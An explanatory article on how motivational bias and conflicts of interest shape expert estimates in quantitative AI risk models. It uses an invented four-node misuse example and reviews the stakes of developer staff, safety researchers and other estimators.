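# Motivational bias and conflicts of interest among experts who estimate AI risk

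## What goes into an AI risk model, and who supplies the numbers?

Motivational bias is a conscious or unconscious distortion of judgement caused by a person's preference for one answer or its consequences. No one can yet measure how likely an advanced AI system is to contribute to a disaster, so companies, governments and researchers who want a figure have to ask experts, many of whom stand to gain or lose from the answer. Some work for AI developers or hold shares in them. Others campaign for stricter rules or have spent years defending a public position on how dangerous the technology is.

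Some experts give such a figure in one step. Risk analysts prefer to ask for estimates of its parts and combine them in an *AI risk model*, which is a chain or network of events that leads from an AI system to harm, with a number attached to each step. Each event or quantity in the model is a *node*, and the number or range of numbers that someone assigns to it is a *parameter*. For example, a model might include the node "an attacker gets the system to help" with a parameter of 30 percent.

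### Chains of events

The method comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers broke a severe reactor accident into smaller failures, put a probability on each and combined them. They drew fault trees, which start from the accident and work back to the failures that could produce it, and event trees, which start from one initial fault and follow its possible consequences forward. People who model AI risk use both, along with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which events change the probability of which others. When new evidence arrives on one part of the network, an analyst can update the whole.

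*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, multiplies three terms: how often something starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse, it splits the first term into the number of people who try and the number of attempts each makes in a year, since AI could raise either.

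The middle term is itself a chain of steps. If every step has to succeed, the probability of the whole chain is the product of the steps' probabilities, provided each one is *conditional* on the steps before it. The expert therefore has to estimate how likely each step is, given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. For two events, the rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). The calculation is different when an attacker has alternative routes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of breaking into a network by phishing or through a software flaw as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the chances of success by each route, because the intruder stays out only if both fail.

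Conditional probabilities account for the order of events, but not for an expert's uncertainty about the AI system itself, which affects many nodes at once. A system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so a panel that underrates the system will set several parameters too low. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models still treat the parameters as independent. One reason is the effort of estimating how each pair is related, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form forty-five.

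### A four-number example

The example below and all its values are invented. A developer has an AI model that could help people carry out a certain kind of attack, and an analyst wants to know how often this will lead to harm above a set size.

| Node | Invented parameter | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts: attacks that people try in a year | 20 | 20 |
| Safeguards: the attacker gets useful help from the model despite its safeguards | 0.3 | 6 |
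| Success: the attack succeeds, given that help | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Severity: the harm exceeds the set size, given success | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The result is 0.03 such events a year, or about one in 33 years if nothing changed. Anterola and colleagues use nearly the same formula (attempts in a year × chance of success × harm per success) to compare the safety limits of different AI companies, but their result is an average amount of harm. The severity node in the invented example instead gives a count of events above a threshold, which fits laws such as California's SB 53. That law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

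The wording of the success node can change the result a lot. Suppose that attackers without the model's help succeed one time in a hundred. The chance that any attacker succeeds, helped or not, is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037. An expert who gave 0.037 instead of 0.1 would be answering a sensible question that isn't the one the node needs, and the result would fall from 0.03 to about 0.011 even if nobody wanted a low number.

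The example ignores that some of the six attackers a year who get help would have succeeded without it. Under the same supposition, at a rate of one in a hundred, they account for 0.003 of the 0.03 events. Many analysts subtract that part and report only the *marginal risk*, the difference from a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers choose different baselines, so two honest estimates for similar models may not be comparable.

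### Why the numbers come from people

An analyst with good records could fill in the table without asking anybody. Cybercrime is the best documented of the dangers modeled this way, but even its records are poor. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI, which counts only what victims report to it, recorded $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. For parameters further along the chain, such as success rates and the effect of different ways of releasing a model, Anterola and colleagues use their own starting assumptions as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to propose a number.

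Tests of AI systems fill only part of the gap. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks with a score, can show that a model is able to do something, but it gives little information about how many criminals will use that ability, or against whom. Incident records are also limited, because the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not note whether an AI system played a part. For the severity node, there is often nothing to count, because the catastrophes in question have not happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to check it against, and the purpose of the model is to avoid those outcomes.

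Risk modellers therefore use *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. In the version that Murray and colleagues follow, an organiser writes a precise question for each node. For one question, experts imagine that a certain coding task is the hardest an AI system can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to develop a given type of malware. Each expert answers alone, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again, and the organiser combines the second set of estimates. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time effort from people with a rare mix of skills. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks for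 *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but ran the full procedure with human experts for only one of them, using nine experts.

### Who the experts are

Four kinds of people supply most of these numbers. Domain specialists, such as penetration testers or virologists, know where real attacks stall and what it takes to get past that point. A developer's own staff know how the safeguards work, what the unpublished tests showed and what misuse appears in the usage logs. Safety researchers know how AI systems fail in ways their developers did not intend, and how tests can miss those failures. Generalist forecasters, who make predictions on many subjects and track their accuracy, know how to turn base rates and scattered evidence into a probability that is neither overconfident nor underconfident.

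Few people belong to more than one of these groups. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that useful estimates need both deep domain knowledge and a good grasp of AI, and that few people have both. People can also be skilled at building AI systems without knowing how they fail. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63 percent of the AI experts who replied were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Some 58 percent did not know the term scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI on work too hard for people to check directly. Forecasters do as well as specialists on some questions, but it is still unclear whether they can judge how much a given AI ability helps with one technical step of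 a cyberattack.

Some analysts, including SaferAI's, also put the questions to language models acting as experts. This is cheap, and in SaferAI's tests the models' probability estimates were close to the human panel's, though their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed more. The method is also awkwardly circular, because the models belong to the same class of systems whose danger they are estimating.

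The scarcity of experts makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. In the invented example, the developer's staff know more than anyone else about the safeguards node, but their employer also has the strongest interest in a low value for that parameter. An organiser who excludes them removes the conflict of interest but also loses their knowledge.

### Conflict of interest and bias

A *stake* is anything experts gain or lose by their estimate: money, a job, standing, a cause, or a position they have taken publicly. A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a stake could distort a judgement, whether or not it does. The US Institute of Medicine similarly defines it as circumstances that put a professional's judgement about a "primary interest" at risk from a "secondary interest". For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's health. For someone who estimates a node in a risk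 model, it is an accurate number for the people who will rely on it. The secondary interest need not be money; *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* includes the desire for professional advancement and the wish to favour family and friends.

Bias is an error in judgement that pushes answers in a consistent direction. An expert can have a conflict of interest without being biased, or be biased without having a conflict. Suppose the true value at the safeguards node is 0.3. An employee with shares in the developer who answers 0.3 has a conflict of interest but is not biased on this question. If an academic with nothing to gain answers 0.05 because she has only read about the safeguards that held, her answer is biased even though she has no conflict.

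The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) governs the expert panels that advise the US government on science. It bars people with a financial conflict unless the Academies can find nobody else with the expertise. People have a conflict if they currently work for a company that the panel's outcome could directly and predictably affect, or if they own at least $15,000 of its shares. Under the policy, a finding of conflict is not an assessment of a person's "actual behavior or character". The policy treats strong opinions separately. People who hold them may serve if they remain open to changing them, but the committee may then need a member who disagrees.

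So the Academies count fewer things as conflicts than the definition above does. A researcher who has warned about AI catastrophe for years, or one who has mocked the idea, has no financial conflict under their rules. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* defends a narrow usage because training, employment and a personal interest in the subject are part of being a scientist. That is a fair warning against treating every opinion as a conflict. But people in AI risk build careers and organisations around a particular answer, and a panel without a single company employee could still strongly favour one side.

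An outsider can establish a conflict of interest from a contract or a share register. To establish that an expert's answer at one node is biased, the outsider would need the true value, and experts are consulted because nobody knows it.

### Who uses the result

Developers use risk estimates to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Regulators increasingly ask for these estimates. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act, for example, calls on developers who sign it to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, which it does not define. Auditors and other outside evaluators check what developers submit. Some participants in the workshop wanted developers to build the baseline risk models and outsiders to challenge them, but said no organisation should sell services to a developer and later audit it.

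For most of these purposes a rough figure is enough, and small changes in a parameter make small differences. When there is a threshold, though, a small change can matter a lot if it moves the estimate from one side to the other. Aviation and nuclear power have long had numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have mostly set limits on model capabilities without stating how much risk is too much, but pressure for numerical limits is growing. For instance, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are getting close to one.

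Suppose a regulator in the invented example refuses release at 0.02 events a year or more. The estimate of 0.03 would block release, but lowering the value at the safeguards node from 0.3 to just under 0.2, with the other parameters unchanged, would allow it. Both supporters and opponents of the release therefore have a reason to care about that node. If the estimate were 3 events a year, or 0.0003, hardly anyone would argue about it.

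Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit may also create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, so that wishful thinking biases the estimates instead of the judgment about what is acceptable. They advise that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend not yet basing decisions on the exact numbers in their nine cyber risk models.

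## How does motivational bias differ from cognitive bias?

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic error in judgement that comes from how people think, whatever they want to be true, whereas a motivational bias comes from what they want. Suppose two experts put the safeguards node of the invented example at 0.15 when the true value is 0.3. Their estimates distort the risk model equally, but for different reasons. One expert remembers last month's tests, in which most attackers gave up, and has forgotten the earlier ones, so the error is cognitive. The other works for the developer and would like its AI model to pass, so the error is motivational.

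### The two definitions

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic gap between an expert's answer and the correct answer given by a formal rule, such as a law of probability. They call a bias motivational when judgements are "influenced by the desirability or undesirability of events, consequences, outcomes, or choices". A contractor who underestimates a project's cost to win the bid does so deliberately, but software developers often underestimate how long their work will take even when they are under no pressure and have nothing to gain.

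Under these definitions, a researcher who knows the right answer can show a cognitive bias, but to show a motivational bias they also need to know why the expert's answer was wrong.

The distinction goes back at least to the 1970s, when analysts at Stanford Research Institute interviewed people to turn their judgement into probabilities. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975) describe the method in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*. A 1972 version of that paper, which appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), defines a bias as any discrepancy between what people answer and what they know. The bias is motivational if people adjust their answers, consciously or not, because of the rewards they expect for different answers. For example, a sales manager may forecast low so that the actual sales make him look good. *A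 Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) adds the example of a project manager who overstates how well a new project will perform to keep the funding coming.

A motive can also make a range too narrow. Some experts hide part of their uncertainty because they think someone in their position ought to know the answer. For example, the head of a team that tests an AI system's safeguards might give a range of 0.25 to 0.35 when she privately thinks anything from 0.1 to 0.6 is possible.

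Spetzler and Staël von Holstein judge bias by comparing an expert's answer with what the expert knows. A faithful report of one-sided knowledge is unbiased in their sense, even if it is far from the truth. They also hold that two people with different information can properly give different probabilities, so disagreement alone does not show that either is biased.

### How people come to believe what they want

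Deliberate misreporting is easy to explain, but it is less clear how an honest expert could arrive at the estimate that suits her. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the psychological research on this question and proposed a mechanism.

Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use on a problem. People with a directional goal search their memory for support and may combine what they find into new theories, but they accept the conclusion only if they could justify it to a neutral observer. The process feels objective to them because they do not notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they would have recalled a different part if they had wanted a different answer.

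In experiments by Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong, people who had been led to think introversion desirable recalled more occasions when they had behaved like introverts, and recalled them faster. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their view of themselves towards the trait they had been led to value. But the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, so people's prior knowledge of themselves limited the shift.

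Similarly, an employee who has watched a third of attackers get past the safeguards could hardly persuade himself that the right figure is 0.01, but he might get to 0.2 by recalling that the successful attackers were unusually skilled. Vague questions probably leave more room for this kind of reasoning. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people are more inclined to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, and less so when they have to use a specific definition. A node worded "the attacker gets useful help" is also ambiguous. Applying the finding to experts' probabilities is an extrapolation, though, since the experiments were about how people see themselves.

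Critics in the 1970s argued that psychologists could explain every apparent case of motivational bias without motives, because people reach flattering conclusions that are plausible given what they already believe. Kunda's reply relies partly on experiments in which people freely argue against their own views and then move towards what they said. They do not shift if they can attribute the arousal they feel to some other cause, and this is hard to explain if they are only drawing inferences. Organisers of expert panels have no comparable test, so the critics' explanation remains possible for any particular estimate.

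Wanting to be accurate does not remove cognitive biases either. Kunda reports that people who expected to justify their judgements anchored less on the first number they saw. But other errors persisted, including the tendency to judge events by how easily examples come to mind. In some studies, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence.

### Five motivational biases in a risk model

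Montibeller and von Winterfeldt divide the modelling of uncertainty into three stages. Analysts choose the events, experts assign probabilities to them, and someone combines the experts' answers. They list five motivational biases, which enter at different stages.

*Confirmation bias* is the unconscious selection of evidence that supports what a person already believes, out of a desire to confirm it. It affects which events analysts choose to include. A team convinced that criminals are the main danger might build the four-node example and never add a node for an AI system that causes harm without anyone asking it to. Careful questioning about the four existing nodes would not correct that omission. In decision trees, which add the available choices to the events, this bias can also affect the probabilities. Researchers have found it in medical diagnosis, judicial reasoning and science as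 well as in experiments. Its classification as a motivational bias is debatable, since people can favour confirming evidence out of habit rather than desire.

*Affect*, an emotional leaning for or against an outcome or option, can influence experts when they assign probabilities. People who like a technology tend to see its benefits as large and its risks as small, and people who dislike it tend to do the opposite. With AI, benefits and risks can rise together, because a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. An expert who admires the model for this ability might therefore set the success node too low, even though the same ability should raise it.

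The *desirability of a positive event*, or wishful thinking, makes people give a higher probability to events they hope for. An engineer who built a filter against misuse hopes that it works, and so may put the chance that attackers get past it at 0.1 instead of 0.3. The evidence comes from games of chance, experts' forecasts, and estimates of project costs and durations. This bias enters when experts assign probabilities, and again when a group combines them by agreeing on a figure instead of averaging, because discussion can push the group further in the direction its members already favoured.

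Undue caution about a negative event pushes estimates the other way. A safety researcher who thinks 0.05 is the best estimate for the severity node may enter 0.1 because underestimating a catastrophe seems worse than overestimating one. Like wishful thinking, this bias arises both when experts assign probabilities and when a group combines them. Much of the evidence concerns the chances people give to events in their own lives, but some risk assessors also choose "conservative" values on purpose at every step. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe the bias's direction inconsistently. In one place they say it gives undesirable events too low a probability, but their definition and examples are about caution. Dread of an event could lead one person to exaggerate the danger and another to deny it.

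The *desirability of an option* bias concerns a choice rather than an event. An employee may have no preference about the severity node itself but want the company to release the model, and so lower whichever parameter makes release less likely. This bias enters when experts assign probabilities. If the analysis also compares courses of action, the bias can enter earlier, because people may leave out alternatives that compete with their favourite, such as delaying the release for three months.

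This bias is the closest of the five to a conflict of interest, and it has the weakest evidence. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report "only anecdotal evidence" for it, citing biased estimates in risk assessments at the UK's environment department, Defra. Their list is therefore a reason to look for the bias in AI risk estimates, but it can't be used to judge how common or how large the bias is.

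### Why motivational biases are hard to correct

Some cognitive biases are easy to correct. In the *conjunction fallacy*, people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, they might think a criminal is more likely to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom than to break in at all. When an analyst explains the error, few people insist on their answer. The analyst can then ask about the break-in and the ransom demand separately, as steps in a risk model. When people neglect base rates, meaning how common something is in general, the analyst can likewise ask for the base rate separately.

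Other cognitive biases, such as overconfidence and anchoring, are hard to correct with either logic or decomposition. The psychologist Hal Arkes attributed some errors to a poor strategy, which people will replace once they see a better one, and others to automatic mental associations, which they cannot simply replace. Following Arkes, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class all five motivational biases as errors of association and put them in the difficult group with overconfidence and anchoring. That fits wishful thinking quite well, but it hardly fits the contractor who understates his costs, since he knows what he is doing.

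A motivational bias may also leave no contradiction for an analyst to point to. Someone who commits the conjunction fallacy gives two probabilities that cannot both be right, but an estimate of 0.15 at the safeguards node breaks no law of probability. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest decomposition to counter wishful thinking and undue caution, but decomposition also gives an expert who wants a low result several parameters to lower instead of one.

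They acknowledge, however, that nobody had tested the techniques analysts use against motivational bias, apart from scoring rules, which reward accurate probabilities. Some of these biases may be easier to correct than they thought.

### Three routes from a stake to a number

Suppose again that the true value at the safeguards node is 0.3 and three employees of the developer each answer 0.15. Ana believes 0.3 but reports 0.15 because she wants the release to go ahead. This is *shading*, or reporting a number higher or lower than one believes. Ben believes 0.15 because he dwelt on the tests that went well and found reasons to discount the others, as Kunda's theory describes. Carl believed 0.15 before he joined the company, and that belief is part of why he applied and part of why the company hired him.

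Carl's stake did not cause his belief, so he has no motivational bias under either definition above. He would give the same number if he sold his shares. A panel of people like Carl would still be wrong in one direction, and averaging their answers would not remove the error. An error that panel members share in this way is called a *common bias*. Campaign groups may similarly attract people who already think the danger is great.

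Finding that employees give lower numbers than outsiders therefore does not show which route produced the difference. Other comparisons could help. Ana's number should rise if she can answer in private, or if she would lose money by being wrong. Ben's would probably stay the same in private, because he believes it. Any estimates Carl published before he joined would show that his view came first. Many people will have taken more than one route. Someone hired as an optimist may become more optimistic after five years among colleagues who reward optimism.

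### One low estimate, three explanations

Suppose most of a panel estimates the success node at about 0.1, but one member, who works for the developer, estimates it at 0.02. Her estimate would lower the invented model's result from 0.03 events a year to 0.006, below the regulator's limit of 0.02. The details that follow are also invented.

She may have anchored on a figure in the organiser's briefing. If it mentioned that attackers without AI succeed one time in a hundred, she may have started at 0.01 and adjusted too little. The organiser could test this by asking similar experts the same question with a different figure in the briefing and seeing whether their answers move toward it. Anchoring also affects people without a stake, and it can raise an estimate as easily as lower it. If the whole panel read the same briefing and only the employee gave a low answer, anchoring is a poor explanation.

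If she reasoned towards a number she wanted, her disagreements with the panel should follow her employer's interests. She would probably also give low estimates on the safeguards and severity nodes, but stay close to the rest of the panel on questions that don't affect the company. She would give a higher figure for a competitor's model with the same test results. This pattern would suggest motivational bias but not prove it, because she knows her employer's model from the inside and may have sound reasons to treat the two models differently.

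She may also have better information. Suppose she ran a trial in which 50 people attempted the attack on a copy of a real network with the model's help, and one succeeded, a rate of 0.02. Colleagues who see the results should move towards her figure. But her reasoning could still be motivated, since on Kunda's account people who reason towards a conclusion they want also have evidence for it, so the panel needs to know what she left out.

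Suppose the company ran another trial with 30 people, of whom six succeeded, and she ignored it because the participants were professional security testers. The success rate over both trials would be seven in 80, or about 0.09, which is close to the panel's figure. Whether the professionals should count depends on who the real attackers are likely to be, and honest experts could disagree about that. If she had called the second trial more realistic before seeing its results, then rejected it afterwards, motivated reasoning would be the more likely explanation. For a node such as severity, where no one can run a trial, the panel might never find out whether motivated reasoning had affected her estimate.

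Even if an expert is clearly biased, her estimate may be no worse than other experts' estimates. Hahn and Harris (2014) note that "bias" has several meanings, including a technical one in statistics, and that statistical bias can sometimes be good. If an attack fails in all five trials, the usual unbiased estimate of its success rate is zero. An expert who enters 0.03 because similar attacks sometimes work is using a biased method, but probably a better one.

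### Does calling an expert biased answer the argument?

One objection is that none of this addresses what the employee claims. If she says that the attack needs equipment that very few people can obtain, her colleagues have to find out whether that is true, and her shares in the company have no bearing on it. Pessimists can also accuse optimists of having salaries that depend on reassurance, and optimists can accuse pessimists of running organisations that depend on alarm. Dan Kahan, who studies how people's values affect their reading of evidence, warns in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning too. He adds that we may notice it only in people who disagree with us, which could itself be motivated reasoning.

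The objection is correct about arguments but weaker for bare numbers. When an expert gives a probability without reasons that others can check, the people using the model have to rely on her judgement, and a stake is a fair reason to rely on it less. They still don't know the right number, though, and replacing her 0.02 with the panel's 0.1 because she owns shares assumes that the rest of the panel is right. When she does give reasons, suspecting bias can still help the panel decide what to check, such as whether she has left out a trial, but the panel then has to argue about the trial rather than her motives.

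## What stakes do people who estimate AI risk have?

The employee in the last example owned shares in the company whose AI model she was assessing. Other panel members can also have stakes, some of which favour a high risk estimate. The table lists the main stakes and the direction in which each would be expected to bias estimates. It does not show whether the groups' actual estimates differ in those directions.

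| Group | Main stakes | Expected push | Nodes it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Salary, shares, loyalty, exit terms | Danger down, capability up | Safeguards, success |
| Safety researchers and advocates | Grants, careers, the cause | Up | Severity, AI acting without instructions |
| Academics and public sceptics | Reputation for a stated view | Towards that view | Severity, how capable AI will become |
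| Outside evaluators | Fees, access to models | Down for a client's model, up for AI in general | Safeguards, success |
| Government officials | Blame, economic growth, military advantage | Either way | Attempts, severity |

### Salary and shares

Developers commonly pay staff partly in shares that *vest* after a set period, meaning that the employee then owns them outright. A blocked release could lower the value of those shares, so staff have a reason to prefer low values at the safeguards and success nodes. Loyalty to colleagues gives them the same incentive, but it doesn't appear in records of share ownership.

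But an accident would also hurt shareholders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to list its shares on the stock market with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In that filing, the company warned investors that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could damage its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Shareholders therefore have some interest in an accurate estimate.

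That interest in avoiding a disaster can be too weak to matter. Suppose an employee of the invented developer holds shares worth $2 million. Blocking a release would cut their value by 5 percent, or $100,000, and a disaster would halve it. If she believes the estimate of 0.03 disasters a year, the release costs her 0.03 × $1 million = $30,000 in expected losses over the first year. She is therefore better off if the release goes ahead, as she would be at any estimate below 0.1. This calculation leaves out the victims' losses. If she can sell her shares soon after the release, she also avoids most of her own expected loss.

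### What departing staff could say

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms gave its staff another reason to keep high estimates of AI risk to themselves. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's report in Vox that the exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or from acknowledging that the agreement existed. One termination letter gave people 60 days to sign a release or lose vested equity, according to extracts from Vox's follow-up that Hasnain reproduces. Gizmodo adds that some had only a week.

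Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox cast doubt on this with company documents signed by Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company backed down on 23 May, promising not to cancel any vested equity and releasing most former staff from the terms, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual.

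Even if a clause like this changes no one's beliefs, it forbids criticism and allows praise, so an analyst who collects published estimates from former employees will find the reassuring ones more easily than the alarming ones. The analyst can infer very little from the silence of former employees who publish nothing.

Confidentiality agreements could also leave an insider on a panel able to give a risk estimate but not the evidence for it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and little duty to share what they know about risk, while confidentiality agreements keep staff from raising concerns publicly. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators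 and an independent body. Five of the thirteen still worked for a developer, and four of those five withheld their names. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for giving few details, but confidentiality agreements would have that effect even if the concerns were sound.

People may also hold back without any threat, even when they approve of their employer's conduct. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in 2023 after working there part-time for a decade. He said he wanted to speak freely about the risks and was not leaving to criticise the company, CNN reported. According to The Canadian Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk more openly* (2023), he thought Google had acted responsibly.

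### Staff who warn about their own industry

Employees with a financial interest in AI also sign public warnings. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

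Signing the letter probably did the employees little harm. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably and Meta declined to comment. A slowdown that binds every company would also leave their competitive positions roughly unchanged. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* quotes a comment by Shantanu Jain, a signer from OpenAI, that by default it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to push the accelerator "all the way down". An employee can therefore want the whole industry to slow down and still want her own company's next release to go ahead.

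The statement contains no probabilities, and its signers disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. His signature alone doesn't show whether he estimates the risk as high.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, four months after joining and two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

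Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but not that he is right, and he now has a public position to defend. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would lead it to do so.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI systems with their makers' goals, stayed at the company when Coxon resigned. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning systems far more capable than people. One would expect his salary to push his estimate down and his field to push it up, so nobody could have predicted it from his stakes alone.

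Other departures are weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in 2026 because, he said, the company had signed a Pentagon contract without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). People can object to such uses of AI whatever probability they give to catastrophe.

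### Is alarm a form of marketing?

Some critics argue that developers benefit from warning about AI risk, because a system that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful, so the warning also advertises it. Such warnings predate the 2026 letters. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that top executives of three leading AI companies were among the more than 350 signers of a statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Some also suspect that large developers want rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

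Coxon rejected the marketing explanation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. But this is his own account of private conversations, and nobody else can check it.

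Anthropic's prospectus, written for people who might buy its shares, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and spent 93 of 335 pages on risk factors. Companies have to disclose risks to investors, though, and Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists are common. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect alarm to attract investors, but legal caution may have shaped the text more than any wish to play the danger up or down.

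Anthropic's views on regulation also complicate the suspicion that it warns about AI risk to bring about strict rules. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk to one federal court, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop US states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. Wiblin campaigns for tougher treatment of AI companies, so his reading is not neutral either. But such a bill would protect a developer's freedom to train models, which is hard to reconcile with a bid for strict rules.

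The marketing argument works better for some nodes than for others. A developer may gain by overstating what its model can do, which raises the success node, but it gains nothing by admitting that attackers get past its safeguards. For the same reason, Hubinger's remark that his company has no plan is hard to explain as advertising. In the invented example, a developer that wanted to look both powerful and responsible might raise the success node from 0.1 to 0.15 and lower the safeguards node from 0.3 to 0.1. The result would fall from 0.03 to 0.015 events a year, which is under the regulator's limit, even though the higher success estimate made the model look more dangerous.

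### Safety researchers and advocates

People who work on preventing AI catastrophe have jobs, grants and a sense of purpose that depend partly on others believing the danger is serious. This would push up their estimates of how severe the harm would be and how likely an AI system is to cause harm without instructions. The usual reply is that anyone after money could earn more by building AI than by warning about it, but people can also be motivated by wanting their life's work to matter.

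Some people who estimate AI risk have a stake in a low number. A researcher who invented a safeguard has an incentive to believe it works. Others may lower their estimates because they expect a high one to damage their credibility with officials or colleagues.

Funders can affect a result without influencing any expert's answer, because they help decide which questions people study. AI Impacts, a research organisation, invited about 20,000 AI researchers to answer a survey on the technology's future, and 2,778 replied. Half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that some of the survey's funding came from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to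 humanity. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, objecting to some questions that required respondents to assume machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task. Such conditional questions are legitimate in a risk model. The answers mislead only if someone reports them as the overall risk without multiplying by the chance that the assumption holds.

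### Academics and public sceptics

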